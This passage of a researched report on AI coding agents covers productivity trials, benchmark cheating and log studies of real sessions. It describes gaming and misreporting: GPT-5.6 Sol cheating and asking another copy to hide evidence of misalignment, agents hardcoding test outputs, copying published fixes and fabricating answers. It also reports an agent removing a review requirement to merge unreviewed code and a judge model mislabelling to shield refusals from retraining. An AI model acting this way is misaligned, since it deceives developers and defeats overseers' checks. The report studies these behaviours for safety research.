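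Acceptance also varies by type of work. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), merge rates have risen over time for new functions, cloud services and user interfaces but fallen for several other categories. The paper's explanations include developers learning to review agents' work and, where rates fell, projects becoming stricter. Merge rates therefore depend on reviewers as well as agents.

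### Whether agents save developers time

Using an agent might not save developers time if they have to rework much of what it writes. METR tested whether AI tools save time in a trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

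The slowdown surprised many experts because the leading models of the time could already complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues. METR thinks the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions makes it slightly less surprising.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

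METR no longer trusts this measurement, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. The trial therefore left out tasks like these, on which AI would have saved 90% of the time.

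Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who did other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, especially when they ran several agents at once.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound, but only very weak evidence for how large the speedup is. An outside reanalysis supports the view that they are a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates an average speedup of 6%, and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial saving. If developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, holding back those tasks will hide some of the benefit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) slightly overstates the data by saying they suggest "material acceleration".

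Later estimates are much higher but rely on weaker methods. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff know how far developers' impressions have differed from measured results.

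Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, uses standard economic models to infer from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as concise as code from before 2025, and as good line for line. The maintainers' complaints about verbose code are a reason to doubt that assumption. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

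### Results from late 2026

The models in use by late 2026 were far stronger than those in METR's review. The best recent figures come from companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the gain may come from better delegation.

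Agents' performance varies more by kind of task than the averages show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs finished models. Coding benchmarks test programming, yet agents did far worse on this demanding kind of programming than on monitoring experiments. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment.

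In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. In the November round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong found that no model met the standard for employees. These tasks go well beyond programming, so the results are weak evidence about code quality in particular. But they show that the best models of late 2026 could meet most of an employer's requirements and still produce work that the employer wouldn't accept.

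OpenAI's engineers have made similar decisions about agents' fixes to ChatGPT. The company used Codex to investigate changes that had slowed the service. In just over three months, Codex ran more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600, according to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026). Around 400 of those led to a proposed fix, but engineers shipped only about 15 exactly as Codex had written them. Agents' suggestions influenced or matched about 50 of the fixes that shipped.

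Fifteen out of 400 is under 4%, far below the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted changes, but the two figures aren't really comparable. Engineers may have left some fixes unshipped for reasons other than quality, and a fix to a live service used by hundreds of millions of people is riskier than a hypothetical merge. Codex was still useful, mostly for finding the cause of a slowdown.

Another OpenAI team used Codex agents to build and ship ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code, according to a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang reported in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The team used several layers of tests, ran agents in sandboxes and reviewed pull requests in batches, but Yang still listed code "slop" among the agents' failures. A new product has few established conventions for an agent to break, and the team could design its checks around agents from the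 start. The maintainers of scikit-learn have neither advantage because their project is much older than any coding agent.

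## GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating on coding tests

A test score can also mislead if the agent cheats. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released widely, and could not get a usable figure. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness.

Suppose the tests for the discount bug try three codes: save10, Save10 and summer5. An honest fix makes the comparison ignore capitalization. An agent could instead write a function that accepts exactly those three strings. Every test would pass, but a customer who typed welcome20 would still get an error message. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. It counts as cheating if it breaks the task's rules.

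METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says that the prompts and the exact wording of a task probably affect how often a model cheats.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

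METR got three very different horizons from the same runs, depending on how it scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The tasks in the set take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears to pass so many of the long tasks that its fitted success rate falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond that range. An estimate of 270 hours for that point is therefore an extrapolation, and it also gives Sol credit for work it didn't do.

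Counting cheating as failure could make the 11.3-hour figure too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut.

Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. It may also bias the result in Sol's favor. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, most of the discarded attempts would have failed, and the remaining runs make the model look better than it is. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

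METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion, the most important one for safety, partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

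### Why METR found the visible cheating partly reassuring

METR saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehavior, and OpenAI told it about further incidents inside the company, including some in which Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR nevertheless called the detection of these incidents "a reassuring sign", since monitoring that catches cheating should also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively, sharing the incidents, and not training against the model's written reasoning, which would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

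This is good evidence that OpenAI looks for misbehavior and reports some of what it finds. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would catch a model that hides its misbehavior well, because Sol's cheating was easy to see.

METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. A fall in visible cheating could mean that training has worked or that models have become better at hiding it. METR thinks nobody can tell which explanation is right using ordinary pre-release tests, which don't give evaluators deep access to a company's internal systems.

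One result for Sol already has this ambiguity. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. According to Transformer, OpenAI warned that Sol could have been less aware of being tested, or could have been aware without writing it down. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

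### How training can reward cheating

AI companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the grader usually runs tests on the finished program. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) points out that this works only if the model can't reach the end state that the grader checks without doing the task.

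Suppose the model's honest attempts at the discount fix pass half the time, but in one attempt out of a hundred it memorizes the three codes, which always passes. The grader gives memorizing full marks, so training makes it more common. After enough rounds, memorizing could replace the honest approach, even though it started out rare and nobody wanted it.

Poolside, which trains its own coding models, saw a sudden jump of this kind. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement learning run whose SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, while other benchmarks showed no such improvement. The test's copies of the projects still contained their later history, including the fixes.

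A comparison of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek also suggests that reinforcement learning increases cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analyzing logs, that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model mainly by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

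### Whether models learn to aim at the grader

Such training could teach a model many separate tricks, or one general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The general habit would be more worrying because it could carry over to situations that the training never covered. It is also hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model with this habit behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want.

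*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to separate the two. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores the grader's preferences, the copy that believes the grader rewards completion should not break the promise more often than the other copy.

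They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the run.

Before it saw any invented documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents saying that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and almost the whole gap came from the documents saying that it rewards honesty. One explanation is that the model already acted as if only completion mattered, but would behave honestly if it thought honesty earned reward.

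The same trend appeared in trivial disputes, such as those over coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader, the preference changed comparatively little across versions. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more responsive to any document. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

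OpenAI did not sell these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The finding also may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the habit appears only after much more reinforcement learning than Olmo received, but nobody has shown that yet.

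*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research published in December with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a theory of when the habit should appear. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick for memorizing discount codes earns reward only on tasks that use such codes, whereas asking what the grader will check can earn reward on every task. *Physics of RL* had put forward a similar hypothesis using a toy model, in which reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was diverse enough.

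When a model learns the wrong lesson, developers normally add training tasks that expose the mistake. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail if the prediction holds, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score as well as an honest one.

### Looking up the answer

A simpler shortcut on SWE-bench Pro is to look up the project's published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes the code editor, had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor could not see which runs had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

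In 57% of all runs, the model found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's saved history.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to download the software packages that projects need. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it hard to dismiss the audit as an attack on a competitor.

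Opus 4.8 depended on copying less than the 63% might suggest. That figure amounts to about 400 runs, but blocking the shortcuts reduced the model's passes by only about 100. It could therefore probably have fixed the bug itself in roughly three quarters of the cases where it copied a fix. The true share may be higher, because the block also prevented honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

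Whether this was cheating depends on the rules. Developers often look up known fixes, and someone with a broken discount page would be glad if the agent did the same. Jain objects that the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can solve a bug, and that a score that includes copied answers doesn't measure that.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

A third kind of evidence comes from agents that can see the tests, or at least their results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming projects, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system. Each project has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination. In a database project, for instance, the visible tests separately check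 grouping rows and joining two tables, and a hidden test does both in one query.

The hidden tests add no new requirements, so an agent that follows the specification should pass both the visible and hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden score from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. The gap rose with project size. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though project size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

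The most extreme case they describe closely resembles the memorized discount codes. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around Codex selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

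Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, the agent built features separately and never made them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A struggling programmer could produce the same result without intending to fool anyone, so "reward hacking gap" is a misleading name for much of what SpecBench measures.

*Building to the Test*, by the Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), describes a similar failure but avoids the word cheating. The researchers asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table as a reusable library (a set of components that other programs can call). They ran this nine times with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine times with GPT-5.5. The 222 tests check how the table behaves in a demonstration page, because nobody can click on a library by itself.

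In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but not how they worked. Eleven of these agents ran the tests, and all 11 passed at least 221. But seven of the 11 had written some of the tested behavior directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version of it was missing or unused.

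To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, the 29 tests for resizing columns all still passed, which shows that the library code had no effect on them. The same change to a properly built library broke 12 of the 29. Another GPT-5.5 run produced no library at all, just one file of 1,758 lines, and the agent still reported that the work was complete. (False reports of this kind also reach ordinary users.)

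The tests in this study were fair, and a correct library would have passed all of them. When the agents had access to the tests, they treated passing them as the whole job. A company that wants to reuse the data table in other products could easily get more value from the version that passes 165 tests than from the one that passes 222.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

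ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), one of the studies Rogero covers, gives models coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. For the discount bug, the instructions might ask for 10% off while the test expects 15%. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions or interfering with the test, so its pass rate is its cheating rate, and no judge has to interpret its behavior.

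| Source | What it counts | Whether more capable models do it more |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Passes on impossible tasks | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| Jain | Points lost without internet and history | Yes for newer Claude models, little change for GPT |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible score minus hidden score | No, weaker models have larger gaps |
| Thaman | Shortcuts taken when an honest solution exists | Varies by training, from 0% to 13.9% |
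| METR | Detected cheating on its software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of any public model |

These results are easier to reconcile if cheating depends on how often a model gets stuck, how willing it is to cheat when stuck, and whether it can find a way. Better models get stuck less often but are better at finding shortcuts. Training affects their willingness, and companies train their models differently, which may be why the exceptions are whole model families and why a family's behavior can change between generations.

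SpecBench mostly measures how often models get stuck, since a weak model that can't make its features work together gets a large gap without cheating. ImpossibleBench makes every model get stuck, so it isolates willingness to cheat and skill at it. Cursor's figures depend heavily on skill at finding answers, and a model doesn't need to be stuck to look one up.

Thaman's results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, but models with near-zero rates took more shortcuts on harder versions. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard tasks, which companies increasingly give to agents.

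A model's effort setting matters as well as its ability. On a related benchmark covering several programming languages, removing internet access and history lowered Opus 4.8's score by between 4 and 5 points at its three lower effort settings and by between 8 and 9 at its two highest, possibly because higher effort gave it more time to search.

Definitions of cheating also differ. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates cheating from other passes that an agent didn't earn. In one case, an agent fetched a web page that contained only an introduction, then said the article confirmed its answer. That is careless or dishonest, but it doesn't exploit the grader. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids such judgments by putting a folder of answers in each of 89 tasks, with a note forbidding agents to explore it. Opening the folder is a clear violation,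 but the method misses every other kind of cheating.

Cheating rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. Blocking shortcuts on SWE-bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by 14 points. Figures for mid-2026 models therefore don't reliably indicate how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra cheats.

### Making cheating harder

The best-supported remedy is to remove opportunities to cheat. When Thaman removed shortcuts from the test environments, for example by hiding the grader's files, the rate of exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. SWE-bench's maintainers have likewise removed later history from the project copies given to agents.

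Newer benchmarks treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuild each program from source and block it from reading the expected outputs when it runs. Some tasks use public tests whose answers an agent could memorize, so the benchmark also runs altered versions of those tests. An altered test for the discount bug would use a discount code the agent had never seen, so the memorized list would fail.

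Stricter checks can also reject honest work, a problem OpenAI found in many SWE-bench tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method that uses agents' successful exploits to repair a grader, then checks that honest solutions can still pass.

Giving the agent more thorough tests is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. On the database project, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 because the agent could now see what it had missed, but on the compiler the gap rose by 25 points. More tests help an agent that can do the work but doesn't know what is missing, and they don't help much if the work is too hard.

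When one method is blocked, agents may also look for another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub during training, agents tried other commands to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. A developer can block the known shortcuts in a small test environment, but this is much harder when an agent works for days with access to many systems.

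### Instructions, training and monitoring

Telling a model not to cheat is easy but works poorly. In a 2025 METR test cited by Rogero, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt said "Please do not cheat." The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the differences between them may be noise, but none of the instructions came close to preventing cheating.

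Ma and colleagues saw a more mixed effect when the prompt said to treat the tests as a development aid and not as the goal. With that warning, all three Claude runs put the tested behavior in the library, compared with one of three without it. GPT-5.5 ignored the warning in both of the runs where it used the tests. Jain reports that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

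Changing the training could do more, because it acts on the model's tendency to cheat. This matters for more than test scores. Rogero cites Anthropic research in which a model that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from complex tasks like those given to coding agents.

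Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still exploit the grader, but it learns to do so as a way of following instructions rather than defying them, and the bad behavior spreads less to other situations. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later tests have found gaps. Anthropic recommends it only as one defense among several.

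OpenAI tried adding a small amount of training on good character traits, such as truthfulness under pressure. The resulting model did better on dozens of evaluations, including ones for reward hacking and deception. This is encouraging, particularly because the improvement extended beyond the ordinary fields, like health and law, that the training data covered. But a model that had learned to guess what graders want would also score well, so these results can't rule out that habit, which Højmark and colleagues measured.

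Reading the model's written reasoning is useful because models often write openly that they are cheating. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the runs with an exploit included an explicit justification for it. One model invented the results of an analysis and wrote that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Companies can have another AI system search the reasoning for passages like this.

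The remaining 28% of those runs contained no such justification, so a monitor also has to check the agent's actions. Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%. Developers can also make the method fail by penalizing a model in training for writing about cheating. Earlier OpenAI research found that the model can then learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning and continue to cheat.

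## What logs of real coding sessions show

Ordinary coding work usually has no hidden test, but an agent can still mislead the developer by skipping a step or exaggerating its success, just as it can mislead readers of a benchmark score by cheating. Two studies from 2026 searched logs of real sessions for such failures. Both found that agents ignore instructions and misreport their work, although serious cases were rare.

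### The sessions

Both studies use SWE-chat, a public collection that Stanford researchers describe in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions come from developers who installed a free tool from Entire.io that saves their conversations with coding agents alongside the resulting code. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories (folders that hold a project's code and history). About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

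Claude Code users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues include mild corrections in that figure, such as a user supplying a detail they had left out, so it isn't a failure rate. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, so users often had to clear up misunderstandings after the work was done.

### How Tang and colleagues found failures

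*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, first released in May 2026) covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories, from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

The paper counts an episode as "misalignment" if the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer then pushed back. The agent doesn't need to have dangerous goals. If the agent fixing the discount bug had rewritten the database against instructions, that would count only if the developer complained in the chat.

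GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It listed 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. Many were wrong. Some described behavior that the developer didn't mind, and others described the agent skipping a step that could have happened outside the log. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 checked each claim against its evidence and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

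GPT-5.4 then labeled what had gone wrong in each episode. The percentages below are shares of episodes and add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What went wrong | All episodes | Code editors | Command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
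| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

### Broken instructions, overreach and false reports

Some of the broken constraints were small irritations, such as an agent that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told it to stop. Others changed the job, as when a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a column and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Tang and colleagues attribute about 74% of these episodes to the agent simply failing to follow a clear instruction. In another 5%, the agent followed its usual practice over the developer's stated preference, for example by adding checks to a script that was supposed to be minimal.

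In controlled tests in *Harness-IF* (2026), coding agents broke 23.8% of rules that required an action and 20.8% of rules that forbade one. A prohibition such as "don't change the database" is therefore not much more reliable than an instruction such as "run the tests". *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* tested three small models and found that they broke a rule more often when it conflicted with values such as security and privacy. Some violations may therefore come from a conflict between the rule and the model's training, in which case repeating the rule may not help much.

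When an agent misreads a developer's intent, the request was often vague. One developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. An agent can also overreach when a developer only asks a question. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

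In a typical case of inaccurate reporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column. The agent's report may have been an honest mistake, and GPT-5.4 couldn't determine the cause of about half of the inaccurate reports, so the 22.6% figure doesn't measure how often agents lie.

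### Editors and command-line tools

Sessions in code editors had about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages, compared with 5 in command-line sessions. But damage by command-line agents more often went beyond the code. Of the command-line episodes with damage, 31% affected the wider project, for example through work saved to the wrong branch, and 8% affected external systems, compared with 13% and 2% of those in editors.

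Tang and colleagues think this is because people give command-line agents broader jobs, including deployment. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. The main differences remained when the researchers compared editor and command-line sessions from SpecStory alone.

### What the failures cost, and the trend

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as a cloud configuration change that destroyed user data. That is about one for every 1,900 sessions, but the estimate is uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time. When the researchers repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, such episodes remained below 2%, so the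 true rate could still be far above the original 0.07%.

Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues take the 91% figure as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence because an episode enters the data only if a developer pushes back. If an agent catches its own mistake first, there is usually no episode to count.

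From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Better agents are a likely reason, though later months also contain more command-line sessions, which have a lower rate. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes, but they didn't necessarily become more common, because the overall rate fell. The shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. The rise in the share of broken constraints is significant in both editor and command-line sessions, but the rise for inaccurate reports is not significant in either group alone.

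A possible explanation is that training rewards code that passes tests, while it is harder to score whether a model follows a developer's rules and reports its work honestly. This fits the evidence on how automatic graders affect model behavior, but it can't be tested with these logs.

### Transluce's search for misleading reports and skipped reviews

In August 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff's work. Transluce looked for two behaviors, whether or not the user objected to them.

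Overselling means that an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or better checked than the evidence in the session supports. An agent would be overselling if it fixed the discount bug and said "all tests pass" without having run any. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a check on the agent's work without the user's permission, even if the agent tells the user about it. An example is switching off an automatic check that blocks a change.

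Either behavior is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. Flagrant cases include those where the agent fabricated records or its reasoning shows it knew its claim was false. Serious consequences include unreviewed code going live and changes that are hard to undo.

The researchers used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. They had Claude Fable draft detailed instructions for it, then revised them by hand and tried them on 100 random sessions. As a further check, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

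In one published example that was judged severe, a user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back with empty answers. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a choice that the user had supposedly made. It wrote these invented choices into a file of decisions, saved the file to the project and presented a summary.

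When the user asked why no questions had appeared and where the answers came from, the agent admitted it had made up the answers. The practical harm was small because the file was on a side branch and the agent undid the change. Transluce still rated the case severe for flagrancy. An agent can misread a test result by mistake, but an empty answer gives it no basis for a specific choice.

In one severe case of monitor evasion, an agent bypassed a project's requirement that a reviewer approve any change before it reached the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own change and then restored the requirement. The merge automatically deployed the unreviewed code.

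### What the percentages are percentages of

| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The rates of 1.8% and 1.9% are shares of the SWE-chat sessions only, and each represents roughly 90 sessions. Across all the sessions, each rate would be about 1.1%. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules and an agent can only evade a review that a rule requires.

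In the earlier study, 22.6% of the episodes where something had already gone wrong involved inaccurate reports. That is about 3,600 episodes, which would affect 18% of sessions if each came from a different one. The true share is lower because some sessions had several, but it is still far above Transluce's 1.8%, partly because Transluce's figure counts only severe cases.

The two results aren't independent. SWE-chat supplied 28% of the sessions in the first study and more than half in the second, so many sessions may appear in both. The 1.8% and 1.9% figures also can't be added to get a combined rate, because a single session can contain both overselling and monitor evasion.

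### What the logs leave out

The developers in SWE-chat all chose to record their work in public. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset lacks company projects with old, poorly documented code. Transluce's own sessions contained almost no severe cases, which shows how much the results can depend on who uses the agent and for what.

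The collection leaves out some failures because the tool doesn't publish a session if the user throws away everything the agent wrote. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that this would fall to 59 if 20% of all sessions had gone unpublished for this reason and scored zero.

The first study relies on complaints, so unnoticed or unreported harm is a bigger gap there. It records no episode when a developer silently repairs faulty code or never discovers the fault. Transluce can catch some of these cases by comparing an agent's claims with the output of its commands. But it found omissions hard to judge, and without the full codebase it often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered.

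AI judges also make mistakes, and sometimes they mislabel on purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes experiments in which models were asked to label sessions where an agent had refused an order on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that the correct one would be used to train future models out of such refusals, and 3% of the time when the stated consequence was reversed. Ordinary coding sessions rarely raise such moral questions, so deliberate mislabeling probably had little effect on the log studies. The risk is still a good reason to use judges from more than one company, as Transluce did while developing its instructions.

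The models are also getting old. The first study ends in April 2026, and most of its sessions don't record which model the agent used. Later controlled tests give mixed results on newer agents:

- In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of 14 setups, which included Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, never took a shortcut and reported the job as done in 12 runs each.
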